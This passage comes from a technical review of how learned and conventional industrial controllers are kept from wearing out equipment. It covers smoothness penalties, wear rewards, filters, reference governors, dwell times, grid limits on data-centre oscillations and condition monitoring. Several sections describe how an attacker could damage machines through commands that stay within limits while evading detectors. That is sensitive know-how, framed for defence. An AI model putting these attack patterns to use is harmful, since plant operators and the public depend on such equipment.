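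| Both penalties | 4.9 A | 9.3° per second | 0.16 |

The controllers with both penalties drew almost 80% less current than Neuroflight, and less than the conventional controller, but they followed the pilot's commands less accurately. The penalties may not explain the whole reduction, because these controllers also had simpler rewards. Lower current should mean cooler motors, but it doesn't directly measure wear.

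The drone results also support penalizing sensitivity to noise. With only the penalty on changes between successive commands, roughness was about 20 times higher in flight than in simulation.

A penalty that is too strong makes a controller sluggish. Kobayashi and Yamanaka trained a simulated four-legged robot to run as fast as possible and found that more smoothing made it perform worse. On a real robot dog, however, their improved penalty made the robot walk more smoothly and use less energy, with about the same tracking accuracy. The robot also kept its balance through sudden changes of direction that made an unpenalized version fall.

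The best penalty weight depends on the task. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) calls choosing it a longstanding challenge. Penalties on large commands can also discourage exploration. When Seyde and colleagues added such a penalty to tasks with rare rewards, the ordinary controllers learned to keep their commands small and never found the reward.

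Kwak and Hwang reduce the conflict by penalizing changes in the rate of change, based on

aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁,

where a is the command at each step. For the steady ramp 10, 12, 14, 16, this expression is always zero. For the jittery sequence 10, 12, 10, 12, its size is 4, although both sequences change by 2 at every step. The controller can therefore still make a large, steady move when the plant needs one.

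None of these penalties measures fatigue. In the earlier pressure vessel example, ten cycles of 1 bar involve the same total movement as one cycle of 10 bar, so a penalty on the size of each change adds up to the same amount for both. But with a fatigue exponent of 4, the ten small cycles together do a thousandth of the damage of the large one. Smoothness penalties are better suited to parts that wear with every movement, such as valve seals.

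### Bounded sensitivity and output filters

Another approach is to build the policy so that it can't react too strongly. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) defines such a policy as one whose sensitivity has an upper bound. In symbols, for any two sets of measurements x and y,

|π(x) − π(y)| ≤ K|x − y|.

K is a Lipschitz constant. If K is 2 percentage points per °C, noise of 0.1 °C can move the valve by at most 0.2 percentage points.

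A single value of K can prevent the controller from reacting sharply when it should, for example when a temperature approaches a danger limit. Some designs therefore let K vary with the state of the plant. These designs need more computation for each decision, which matters on a drone but probably not in a plant that changes its setpoints every few minutes. Low sensitivity doesn't prevent slow, large cycles, because the measurements change during such a cycle.

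Cheng and colleagues train the policy on recorded commands and on how quickly those commands changed, which requires no special network. This made the policy's commands smoother in simulated tasks. The method should work best when the records come from a controller that was gentle on the equipment, since the policy learns from how quickly that controller changed its commands.

The simplest approach is a filter between the policy and the actuator. This works well with conventional controllers, but Mysore and colleagues found it unreliable with learned ones. A filter delays and weakens each command, so the machine no longer responds as it did in training, and the policy may overcompensate. In their simple tracking problem, two kinds of filter caused minor overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control.

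The policy can be trained with the filter in place, but it then needs a record of recent measurements and commands, which makes learning harder. Mysore and colleagues had some success with this on simple tasks but not on the drone. Any external filter or limit added to a learned controller should therefore be tested with that controller, even if it worked well with the previous controller.

### Putting wear into the reward

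Designers can instead put a price on wear, as Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) did for a simulated house with a heat pump in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*. They assumed that a replacement compressor costs €2,000 and lasts 150,000 starts, so they added 1.33 cents per start to the controller's costs for electricity and discomfort. They also penalized starts that came too close together.

They trained two controllers with this reward, using the algorithms SAC and PPO. The table compares them with the heat pump's ordinary controller over two-week periods.

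| Period and controller | Compressor starts per day | Change in discomfort | Change in running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest period, ordinary | 1.07 | – | – |
| Coldest period, SAC | 0 | −91% | +11% |
| Coldest period, PPO | 4.29 | −18% | −31% |
| Typical period, ordinary | 1.50 | – | – |
| Typical period, SAC | 0 | −33% | +53% |
| Typical period, PPO | 2.64 | −4% | −38% |

The SAC controller avoided the wear penalty by never switching the compressor off. The PPO controller alternated between full power and off, and started the compressor more often than the ordinary controller. A wear penalty therefore doesn't guarantee less wear, because the result also depends on the learning algorithm.

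The SAC result may not carry over to a real heat pump. The simulation counted the compressor as running at anything above 0.1% of its capacity, but Ahmed and colleagues note that a real variable-speed compressor needs at least 10 to 20%. In the typical period, the SAC controller ran it at 9.8% on average, so a real compressor would probably have had to stop at times.

Ahmed and colleagues calculate that, in the coldest period, the avoided starts were worth about twice the extra running cost. This is doubtful because the ordinary controller's reported energy use was about 3.5 kilowatt-hours in two weeks, or 10 watts on average, which is far too little to heat a house. The benchmark they used normally gives costs and energy per square metre of floor. If these figures are per square metre, a 100-square-metre house would cost about €10 more to run, to avoid 20 cents' worth of wear.

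The PPO controller's switching wasn't a serious threat either. At 4.29 starts a day, the compressor would take almost a century to reach 150,000 starts. The controller made a decision only every 15 minutes, so it could start the compressor at most 48 times a day. At that rate, 150,000 starts would take less than nine years.

### Fatigue in wind turbines

It is harder to penalize a learned controller for wear when the wear depends on the loads inside a structure. In *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026), learned controllers steered three simulated wind turbines in a line. Turning a turbine slightly away from the wind reduces its output but deflects its wake, the slow and turbulent air behind it, away from the next turbine. This can raise the farm's total power.

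The controllers could turn each turbine by up to 30 degrees either way, at no more than 0.25 degrees per second. When rewarded only for power, they generally increased the fatigue load on the blades of a downstream turbine, even though every command stayed within both limits. The load on the front turbine fell.

Åstrand and colleagues then trained controllers with the reward

P/P₀ − 1 − max(0, Δ − L),

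where P is the farm's power, P₀ is its power under ordinary control, Δ is the fractional increase in the highest fatigue load, and L is the permitted increase. The penalty is zero until the load exceeds the limit. They used limits of 10, 20 and 30%.

In a test with wind patterns that weren't in the controllers' training, the 20% and 30% versions reduced the increase in load, usually with some loss of power. The load under the 10% version fluctuated around its limit and sometimes exceeded it. The test covered only 50 minutes of simulated operation with one set of controllers for each limit, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

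Glass-fibre blades typically have a fatigue exponent of about 10, so a load that stayed 10% higher would use up their fatigue life about 2.6 times as fast.

The reward also depends on an accurate estimate of wear. Åstrand and colleagues used a neural network that estimates the load from ten-minute averages, and they warn that it may miss the effects of a turbine swinging back and forth. A controller could therefore earn a good reward while causing wear that the estimate misses. *WFCRL* (2025), a set of standard test problems for wind-farm control, limits how long each turbine spends turning as a separate safeguard.

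### How engineers limited switching in real buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-documented tests on real equipment. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked with the building-equipment company Trane to control the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Each plant had several chillers, the refrigeration machines that cool water for the building. The reward counted only energy use, so the engineers had to protect the chillers in other ways.

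Every five minutes, the system generated up to 100,000 combinations of setpoints and equipment settings that satisfied 59 rules about permitted actions. For each one, neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 measurements, such as water temperatures, over the next 15 minutes. The system discarded combinations that seemed likely to break a limit and, of the rest, usually chose the one with the lowest expected energy use. In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 in a full day, it tried a promising but less certain option.

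The engineers allowed each chiller to turn on and off no more than once every two hours. The neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short to determine whether the remaining chillers would be enough for the next two hours. Luo and colleagues therefore used handwritten rules to choose how many chillers to run and let the networks choose the other settings. The existing controls still set the order in which the chillers started, because that order had to balance their running hours over several weeks.

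If no acceptable action remained, or if the system broke a limit by too much, the building's original controller took over. Operators could also switch back to it at any time.

The learned and original controllers ran on alternate days for three months at each site. After adjusting for weather and cooling demand, Luo and colleagues found energy savings of about 9% on the campus and 13% in the commercial building. The test shows how to limit switching, but they didn't report chiller starts or any measure of wear, so we can't tell how much equipment life this saved.

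A simple rule for choosing how many chillers to run may use little more energy than a learned controller. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) tested a learned controller that chose the number of chillers and a water temperature in a simulated plant. The controller used at most 1.3% less energy than a well-tuned conventional rule.

Minimum running times are also useful in industrial refrigeration. *Holding the Cold* (2026) describes a controller that must keep each compressor on for a set time after starting it, to prevent damage from repeated switching. The controller can run a compressor at full power during this time, cool the rooms more than necessary, and then leave the compressor off, though some of the extra cooling may be wasted. A reward term that discourages frequent switching is less certain to prevent it. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement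 Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) uses such a term for chillers, but the controller can still switch them often if the other rewards are large enough.

Progress since the tests by Luo and colleagues has been uneven. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning saved 14 to 21% of energy in a working data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real installations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work of Luo and colleagues as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

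Companies are still testing AI control of cooling. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports a trial due to start in July 2026, but doesn't say whether the system uses reinforcement learning. The chemical, gas and refining companies described earlier already run learned controllers in continuous production, but there seem to be no public figures on how the controllers affect valve or pump wear.

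### Telling malicious wear from the ordinary kind

Carelessly designed rewards and limits both fail to account for some of the wear that commands cause. An attacker can look for the most harmful commands, and so could damage equipment much faster than a flawed controller would by accident. But a flawed controller might run for years at every site that uses the same product.

A learned controller that reacts strongly to small changes in its measurements could also make an attacker's work easier, because slightly false readings could make it move equipment far more than usual. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trains a simulated wind-farm controller to cope with deliberately harmful sensor errors. But the reward counts only power, so training does not reward the controller for resisting errors that increase wear without reducing output.

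Irregular control may make malicious wear harder to notice. Suppose a conventional controller moves a valve about 40 times a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and an alarm sounds when the count is three standard deviations above average. On an average day, an attacker would have to add 15 movements to set off the alarm. If a learned controller moves the valve 400 times a day, with a standard deviation of 80, the attacker would have to add 240, which is six times the conventional controller's daily total.

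Luo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that normal behaviour is harder to define under a learned controller, though they weren't studying attacks. The original controllers in their buildings kept many settings constant, while the learned one tried a wide range. Sensor readings also drifted over time and jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. No published experiment seems to compare how well operators can detect malicious wear under learned and conventional control.

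This problem can be avoided. With both smoothness penalties, the learned drone controllers sent steadier commands than the conventional one, which should make unusual movements easier to spot. If a plant records the policy's inputs and any random choices, engineers can also recalculate what the policy should have commanded. A mismatch would show that something had altered the command, but the check can't rule out false sensor readings or prove that the command was gentle on the equipment.

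## What kinds of limit work better than fixed ones?

Dynamic limits usually work better than fixed ones because they depend on the timing, frequency or likely effect of commands. A well-chosen one can block a harmful pattern of commands while leaving operators most of the normal range. But every dynamic limit requires some knowledge of how the equipment moves or wears out, and for many machines nobody has that data.

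| Limit | What it measures | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-band limit | The size of swings at certain frequencies | Resonance at known frequencies | Natural frequencies outside the band, and slow wear |
| Input filter | Recent commands | Patterns that build up to a dangerous state | Outside disturbances and errors in the model |
| Reference governor | The plant's present state and predicted path | Commands that would take the plant past a limit | False readings, and damage below the limit |
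| Minimum dwell time | The time since the last switch | Rapid starts and stops | The size of each change |
| Cycle or wear budget | The number of past cycles, or their estimated damage | Fast wear | Sudden damage, and errors in the estimated life |
| Combination rule | What several devices are doing at once | Harmful coincidences | Combinations that nobody foresaw |

### Filtering every command

A filter uses recent commands to alter each new one before it reaches the actuator. The carriage on a spring takes 6.3 seconds for a full swing and breaks if it moves more than 5 cm from the centre. A simple filter could pass on about half of every change in the command at once and the rest 3.1 seconds later, after half a swing. The delayed part sets off a swing opposite to the one already under way, and the two cancel. Engineers call this input shaping and use it on cranes to keep hanging loads steady.

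With this filter, no series of commands between −1 and 1 can move the carriage more than 1 cm from the centre if it starts at rest. The carriage can cross from one side to the other in 3.1 seconds, compared with about 32 seconds under the safe rate limit. However, the filter has to match the machine. If the real natural frequency were 10% lower than the engineer assumed, the worst series of commands could move the carriage more than 10 cm.

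Escudero and colleagues designed a more general filter for plants with several actuators. It consists of two equations,

x′ = Ax + Bc and f = Cx + Dc,

where c is the set of commands from the controller, f is the set that the actuators receive, and x is the filter's memory of past commands. An optimization program chooses the numbers in A, B, C and D.

The program constructs an ellipsoid that contains every state the plant could reach through the filter, as Kafash and colleagues did for fixed limits. This ellipsoid must lie inside the safe set. The filter must also leave the commands reasonably intact, so for a sine wave of any frequency, the filtered command f can differ from the original command c by at most γ times the size of c. The designer chooses γ, which sets how much performance the plant can lose for the sake of safety. Among the filters that meet both conditions, the program looks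 for the one with the smallest ellipsoid.

The safety condition covers every command within the original size bound, whether an attacker, a faulty program or an operator sent it. The filter has to run somewhere the attacker can't reach.

The method is more persuasive than its one worked example, in which two actuators drive a process and γ is set to 0.61. The published numbers imply that the filter cuts every command to about 45% of its size, whether the command is steady or changing quickly. Escudero and colleagues present the filter as less restrictive than a static bound because it can treat frequencies differently, but in this example it hardly does. The plant has no resonance, so treating frequencies differently would have gained little.

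The plant also seems to have been safe without the filter. The largest permitted command can bring an actuator's state only to 1.33, while the safe set extends to about 8. The original ellipsoid extended outside the safe set only because it was several times larger than the set of states the plant can reach. Escudero and colleagues describe the work as "some preliminary results and an academic example".

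The method assumes a linear plant that is stable without control. The example also assumes that attackers keep the process within its normal range to avoid notice. A designer can drop the second assumption, but the safety condition then becomes harder to meet. Escudero and colleagues suggest that the filter would be less restrictive if it had secure measurements of the plant.

### Predicting what a command will do

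A reference governor uses such measurements. Each time someone requests a new setpoint, it simulates what the plant would do next and, if necessary, grants only part of the change. If v is the present setpoint and r the requested one, the governor applies

v + κ(r − v),

where κ is the largest number between 0 and 1 that keeps the predicted path within the limits, assuming no further changes. If κ is 0, the setpoint stays where it is. An earlier prediction has already shown that to be safe, so the governor always has a safe choice.

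Suppose an attacker sends the carriage the square wave that, without the governor, would break it on the third swing. The governor passes the first two commands in full, and the carriage peaks at 1.97 and 3.88 cm. The third command, 1, would take it to 5.73 cm, so the governor applies only 0.63. At the next reversal, it replaces −1 with −0.08. A controller trying to calm the carriage could still use the whole command range, which the rate limit would not have allowed.

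However, the attacker could keep the carriage swinging just inside 5 cm indefinitely, which might break the spring through fatigue. The predictions also depend on an accurate model and position readings that haven't been falsified. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller used a similar method, discarding actions that were predicted to break a limit.

Operators can also make the prediction before a job begins. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many processors can train a model together without causing an excessive slow swing between generators. The limit depends on how often the processors pause to exchange results. The paper applies the formula to a test network with a natural swing at 0.6 hertz, which a job excites most strongly if its processors pause every 1.67 seconds.

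At that rate and with 5% damping, the largest safe job uses 111,500 processors. If each repetition takes 2 seconds, the limit rises to 423,500, counting only the job's main frequency. An operator could therefore make a large job safe by slightly changing its timing. At the original rate, the limit falls to 66,900 processors if the damping is 3%, so an operator who overestimated the damping could approve an unsafe job.

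A complete check must also include higher frequencies, because the power rises and falls abruptly. In the example, the component at twice the job's frequency is 81% as large as the main one, so a job that repeats every 3.3 seconds could excite the same swing. The method also relies on the customer keeping to the declared timing. It protects the grid's frequency and was not meant for turbine shafts.

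### Waiting times, budgets and combinations

A minimum dwell time keeps equipment on or off for a set period after each switch, and its protection is easy to calculate. If a part survives N starts and the control system enforces a time T between them, starting can't wear the part out in less than

N × T.

The heat pump compressor described earlier has a hypothetical life of 100,000 starts. With a minimum gap of one hour between starts, an attacker could cause at most 24 a day, slightly more than the ordinary 20, so those starts would last more than 11 years. A gap of ten minutes would allow 144 a day, which could use them up in less than two years. In most plants the rule should delay only starts, because operators must be able to stop a machine in an emergency.

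A wear budget adds up the estimated damage from past cycles and restricts further cycles when the total reaches an allowance. An allowance of about 417 full cycles a month would let the pressure vessel that can survive 100,000 of them last 20 years. Operators could still fill or empty it in minutes when necessary, whereas the rate limit would make them take almost an hour every time. An attacker who cycled the vessel every ten minutes would exhaust the month's allowance in about three days, but would use up only 0.4% of the vessel's life.

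If the control system blocks all cycles beyond the allowance, an attacker can halt production by using it up, and honest operators can do the same in a busy month. A gentler response would slow further cycles down or require someone to approve each one. The allowance also runs out sooner if the designer leaves a wide margin for errors in the equipment's estimated life.

Some rules limit combinations of devices, like the interlocks between valves and pumps described earlier. These rules can be looser than separate limits, because each device may use its full range while the others aren't moving. But a plant with 20 devices has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so engineers can usually check only the combinations they already suspect are harmful.

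### From shaft strength to a limit on the load

Grid operators are now trying to apply several of these ideas to data centres, whose oscillating demand could wear out generator shafts. In a January 2026 example, Zhang and Rose at ERCOT divide a shaft's endurance limit of 0.1 per unit (a tenth of the machine's rating) by an amplification of 10. This gives 0.01 per unit, which is the 1 MW mentioned earlier for a 100 MW generator.

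This limit applies at the generator, but a data centre can control only the power at its own connection. Usually only part of the variation in that power reaches any one generator. If a fifth of it did, the data centre could vary its power by 1/0.2 = 5 MW. Zhang and Rose would repeat the calculation for every nearby generator and use the lowest result as the data centre's limit.

A limit at the load is easier to enforce, but it can go out of date because a new power line or generator may change how the variation spreads. The first data centre at a location can also use up the whole margin, so the next one has to keep its power draw nearly constant.

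The amplification of 10 is only an illustration. *Data Center Load Fluctuations and Impact on Generation* (Arritt, Prescott and Chitic-Foldi, 2026) gives simulated values for two large machines. The last column of the table applies the same endurance limit of 0.1 to those values.

| Machine | Frequency | Amplification | Largest safe variation at the terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal unit, 892 MVA | 15.7 Hz (torsional mode) | About 26 | 3.4 MW |
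| Thermal unit, 892 MVA | 6 Hz | About 1 | 89 MW |
| Nuclear unit, 1,500 MVA | 15.8 Hz (torsional mode) | About 12 | 12.5 MW |
| Nuclear unit, 1,500 MVA | 6 Hz | About 1 | 150 MW |

With 1% damping, the thermal unit's amplification fell from 26 to 16, so a mistake about damping can change the safe limit considerably.

Power readings at a generator's terminals can be a poor guide to the danger to its shaft. ERCOT's *Investigation into Vulnerability of Synchronous Machines* (2025) simulated a 100 MW generator with a torsional mode at 12 Hz, next to a load whose power swung by about 77 MW. When the load cycled at 2 Hz, the generator's output varied by 33 MW and the alternating torque in the shaft was 0.23 times the shaft's rating. At 12 Hz, the output varied by only 12 MW, but the torque was more than five times the rating. Adding impedance between the generator and the load halved the variation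 in output but reduced the torque by only a tenth.

### The method of Hossain and colleagues

Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life*, turned this approach into a complete method. They start with a mass-and-spring model of the shaft. For each section of shaft and each frequency, the model gives a gain G, the stress caused by each megawatt of variation at the terminals. The Goodman relation gives the largest alternating stress s that the steel can endure on top of its steady load. The largest safe variation for that section and frequency is then

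s/G.

If a section could endure 20 megapascals and each megawatt added 2, the limit would be 10 MW.

Hossain and colleagues also calculate a limit to protect the turbine blades, which can vibrate when the machine's speed varies. The limit for the whole generator is the lowest one across all sections and frequencies. If the power varies at several frequencies at once, the sizes of the variations must add up to less than this limit. This is cautious because it treats every variation as if it were at the worst frequency. For two generators in a small test network, the limits were 1.17% and 1.02% of their ratings, close to ERCOT's illustrative 1%.

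The next step is to find how much of the variation in a data centre's power reaches each generator. Hossain and colleagues use a standard calculation of power flows, holding the generators' internal voltages constant because they can't change instantly. At one location, 28.34% of the variation reached the generator that set the limit. That generator could tolerate 9.18 MW, so the data centre could vary its power by 9.18/0.2834 = 32.4 MW either side of the average.

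A more detailed model gave a limit of 71 MW there. At another location, the simple method gave 11.5 MW and the detailed model gave 74 MW. The simple method was therefore safe in both cases, but it would have needlessly ruled out some large variations.

When there are several data centres, the method imposes a combination rule for each generator,

k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + … ≤ P,

where P₁, P₂ and so on are the variations of the data centres, each k is the share that reaches the generator, and P is what the generator can tolerate. An optimization program looks for the largest total variation that satisfies every such rule, while giving each data centre at least a minimum fraction of what it could have alone.

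Hossain and colleagues tested this on a network with 12 possible sites. A data centre on its own could vary its power by 35 to 84 MW either side of the average, depending on the site. When all 12 varied their power up to those limits together, the variation at one generator reached 55.6 MW, almost three times its limit of 18.8 MW, and a fatigue calculation predicted that the generator's shaft would break. The combined rule reduced the sites' limits to between 6 and 13 MW, and all the simulated shafts then stayed within their safe stress.

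The results come entirely from simulation, using typical values for damping and the properties of the steel. Tesla, which sells batteries that can smooth a data centre's demand, funded the research and employs two of the researchers. None of this makes the calculation wrong, but the limits need checking against measurements on real machines.

### Capping change over time or frequency bands

Individual limits of this kind require a study for each location and new studies whenever loads or generators change. The alternative is a single limit for every large load. In February 2026, Zhang and Rose proposed in *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration* that a load should not repeatedly change by more than 10 MW within five seconds. They had simulated power variations at every high-voltage connection point in Texas, assuming that each generator could tolerate a variation of 1% of its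 rating. The number of affected power stations rose sharply as the variations grew from 5 to 25 MW.

Other grid companies have chosen very different rules. *Large Load Performance Requirements* (Hossain and colleagues and Rashwan and Meridji, 2026), an industry report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, describes several of them. The entry for ERCOT uses ERCOT's June 2026 wording.

| Grid company | Limit on a large load | Type of limit |
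|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | 10 MW from lowest to highest within any five seconds, counting only variations between 0.1 and 55 Hz | Both |
| American Transmission Company (ATC) | Oscillations of at most 25 MW within five seconds, for loads over 200 MW | Change over time |
| Alberta Electric System Operator | Oscillations of at most 16 kW per tenth of a second and 160 kW in total | Change over time |
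| Long Island Power Authority | 3.5 MW either side of the average in any two neighbouring frequency steps from 5 to 55 Hz | Frequency band |
| Southern Company | As little variation as possible in four bands, with automatic disconnection if oscillations persist | Frequency band |

A cap on change over time is easy to check but treats all frequencies alike. A swing of 20 MW from lowest to highest once a second would break ERCOT's limit, although it is too slow to excite a torsional mode directly. A swing of 9 MW at exactly a torsional frequency would comply. Long Island's rule allows the slow swing but forbids the fast one, which is 4.5 MW either side of the average. However, it also allows several variations at widely separated frequencies, which could add up to a larger one and excite several torsional modes at once.

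ERCOT's June wording combines the two types. *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) keeps the five-second window but adds a filter that removes changes slower than 0.1 Hz, such as a gradual rise over several minutes. It also drops the word "repetitively". The February version exempted occasional large steps, but the new one appears to forbid any sudden step of more than 10 MW.

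Even this limit might not protect every generator. If the torque in ERCOT's 12 Hz simulation falls in proportion to the load's swing, a 10 MW swing would still cause an alternating torque of 0.66 of the rating, more than six times the assumed endurance limit. This case is extreme because the generator is small and sits right beside a load that cycles at the frequency most harmful to it. A uniform limit also doesn't stop the loads of several compliant data centres from swinging in step. In April ERCOT acknowledged that such correlated variations might need a separate remedy.

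Rashwan and Meridji recommend that grid companies forbid forced oscillations by default. If a company permits some, they advise a margin for errors in the model. For example, if a study finds a dangerous frequency at 14 Hz, the load might have to avoid everything from 12 to 16 Hz.

### What grid operators have adopted

ATC's limits took effect in 2025, but ERCOT's were still a proposal in July 2026, according to *Large Load Development*, an update from Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in the state. There seems to be no public sign that ERCOT has adopted them since. Rashwan and Meridji describe Alberta's requirements as a draft.

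Texas has adopted rules on a different problem, which is how to keep large computing loads connected when the grid's voltage or frequency is briefly disturbed. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) lists the requirements, which take effect on August 1, 2026. Grid operators have treated this problem as more urgent. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, reports that data centres in Dominion Energy's area cut their demand by about 3.8 gigawatts in July 2026, after a fault that the grid had cleared normally.

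Federal regulators had ordered NERC to file its first standards for computing loads by the end of 2026. According to Meier, the August drafts required studies, better data and recording equipment at data centres. NERC deliberately left out technical details that are still changing or vary between regions. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, submitted separate proposals to the regulators in November.

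### When nobody knows what the machine can bear

All these shaft calculations need an endurance limit, which is often unavailable. In October 2025, three months before its worked example, ERCOT asked manufacturers and generator owners whether 0.1 per unit was a reasonable value. It also asked whether a variation of 2% or 10% at the terminals might be acceptable at any frequency. Owners still had no exact answer in January.

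Arritt and colleagues explain that the usual mechanical design of turbines and generators doesn't account for this kind of load. Engineers often know a shaft's natural frequencies but not its endurance, and they may know neither for blades and other attached parts. For old machines, the manufacturer may no longer have the original calculations, and wear may have reduced the margin. Measuring a shaft's vibration can reveal its natural frequencies but not how much stress the steel can bear.

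Without these figures, operators have to choose a cautious limit, which can be expensive. A data centre can smooth its demand with batteries or capacitors, but it has to buy them. It can also restrict how quickly its processors change power, which may slow the computing, or give them low-priority work during pauses, which uses more electricity. Zhang and Rose argue that a strict uniform limit also has benefits, because it lets new loads and generators connect without long studies. Arritt and colleagues also prefer protection at the load, because disconnecting a generator to protect it would remove power that the grid may need.

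### Limits that software can't change

Every limit described so far can fail if an attacker rewrites it, as happened to the limits in the centrifuge drives at Natanz. Running the limit on a separate device with no network connection makes this harder. Cyber-informed engineering goes further: engineers identify the worst consequences of an attack and, where possible, make them physically impossible. Idaho National Laboratory, where the Aurora test took place, developed the approach, and the US Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in 2022.

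The simplest physical limits restrict what the equipment can do. A small enough pump can't produce a dangerous pressure, a narrow opening restricts the flow however far the valve opens, and a mechanical overspeed trip cuts off a turbine's steam without any software. A hardwired timer can enforce a dwell time. Slow valve gearing and surge tanks limit pressure surges in pipelines.

Engineers can also make the machine more tolerant. A shock absorber that raised the carriage's damping ratio from 0.01 to 0.13 would make its original static bound safe against any series of commands. Operators would keep their full range, and no one would need to maintain a filter matched to the natural frequency. A stronger shaft or weld can bring everyday stress below the endurance limit.

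Physical limits are better when the harm would be sudden or irreparable and the same limit suits every way of running the plant. They also help when the plant can't be modelled well, because a generous margin of strength protects against patterns that nobody predicted. They suit new equipment better than old, since replacing a shaft costs far more than changing a program.

A physical limit is a poor choice when the safe value depends on the plant's recent history. The pressure vessel, for example, can withstand an occasional fast cycle but not one every ten minutes, and a valve geared to prevent frequent fast cycles would also prevent occasional ones. Physical devices also need testing, as the wrongly configured relief valve at Bellingham shows.

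## Can condition monitoring catch the damage in time?

Condition monitoring can catch slow damage, such as bearing wear or fatigue, if someone acts on the warning before the part fails. It is usually too slow for a pressure surge, which can burst a pipe within seconds. It is most useful where nobody knows enough about a machine to set good operating limits, because engineers can watch a bearing deteriorate without knowing exactly how much stress it can withstand.

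### What engineers measure

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | Imbalance, misalignment, worn bearings and gears | Cracks too small to change how the machine moves |
| Temperature | Friction, poor cooling, loose electrical joints | Damage that gives off little heat, such as most fatigue |
| High-frequency sound | Growing cracks, leaks, cavitation | Faint signals in a noisy plant |
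| Metal particles in oil | Wear in gears and bearings | Parts that the oil doesn't reach |
| Motor current and voltage | Broken rotor bars, failing insulation, changes in load | Wear that doesn't affect the motor |
| Battery capacity and resistance | Ageing of the cells | One weak cell, if the instrument measures only the whole pack |

The frequency of a vibration helps identify its source. An unbalanced rotor shakes once per turn, while a pit in a bearing causes a knock each time a ball rolls over it. Plants often monitor their most important machines continuously. A technician may check the rest with a handheld instrument once a month.

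Prognostics uses the trend in such measurements to estimate how long a part will last. Aftabi, Li and Sharkey (2023), in *An Integrated Cyber-Physical Risk Assessment Framework for Worst-Case Attacks*, use a common model in which a wear signal W changes at each time step according to

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + θ + e,

where θ is the average wear per step under the present operating conditions and e is random variation. If the part fails when the signal reaches F, its expected remaining life is

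(F − W)/θ.

Suppose a pump's vibration is 4 millimetres per second and rises by an average of 0.02 a day, and its bearing will fail when vibration reaches 7. The bearing's expected remaining life is 150 days. If the daily change has a standard deviation of 0.05, that estimate could easily be wrong by a month.

Suppose that new commands double the rate of wear. After 56 days, the extra rise in vibration is three times the accumulated random variation, so an engineer can be fairly sure that something has changed. By then, the vibration has reached about 6.25 and the bearing has only 19 days left. A simple alarm set at 5.5 would sound after 38 days, but normal wear would also trigger it later, so the alarm wouldn't by itself show that anything was wrong with the commands.

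### Is the warning early enough?

Monitoring prevents a failure only if

delay × rate of damage < margin left.

The delay runs from the first harmful command until the harm stops. It includes the time before the damage becomes measurable, the wait for the next measurement, and the time people need to analyse that measurement, decide what to do and act.

In a hypothetical fast case, a generator shaft is twisting 20 times a second and can survive another 12,000 cycles at that stress. In a slow case, the hypothetical pressure vessel that survives 100,000 full cycles has 40,000 left when someone begins cycling it every ten minutes, or 144 times a day.

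| Monitoring | Delay | Cycles before the harm stops | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft: an operator investigates an alarm | 15 minutes | 18,000 | No |
| Shaft: an automatic trip | 10 seconds | 200 | Yes |
| Vessel: yearly inspection, then 30 days to act | 395 days | About 57,000 | No |
| Vessel: six-monthly inspection, then 30 days to act | 213 days | About 31,000 | Yes |
| Vessel: weekly count of pressure cycles, then a week to act | 14 days | About 2,000 | Yes |

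The inspection delays assume that the cycling starts just after an inspection and that the next one finds the crack. The weekly count is much faster because it measures the cause of the damage, which can be detected before a crack is visible.

Damage often speeds up as a crack grows, so engineers should use the highest rate they expect. They should also allow for errors in the margin, since life models can be wrong by a factor of ten.

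Escudero and colleagues expect that hidden attacks tend to be slow. If so, monitoring has more time to detect the damage, but the damage is also harder to distinguish from normal wear.

### Checking readings against a model

Another kind of detector uses a model of the process to predict each reading. If an inlet valve is open, for example, the level in the tank should rise. The difference between the reading and the prediction is called the residual, r. A stateless test sounds an alarm whenever one residual exceeds a threshold. A stateful test also remembers smaller differences, for example by calculating

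Cₖ₊₁ = max(0, Cₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

and sounding an alarm when C exceeds a threshold. The designer sets δ slightly above the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that C stays near zero unless the readings keep disagreeing with the model.

These detectors can react within seconds or minutes, but they check for false readings and for commands altered on the way to the equipment. If an attacker sends harmful commands through the ordinary controller and leaves the readings alone, the model receives the same commands and predicts their effects correctly. The pressure vessel could cycle every ten minutes until it cracked, and the residual would not look unusual.

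A process model therefore does little to detect a within-envelope attack unless the attacker also tries to hide the effects. It can then be very useful. In Krotofil's demonstration, for example, the false flow reading did not match the pressure across the cavitating pump. *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems* (2024) describes attacks that no statistical test of the residual can reveal, and proposes also monitoring for a loss of control performance.

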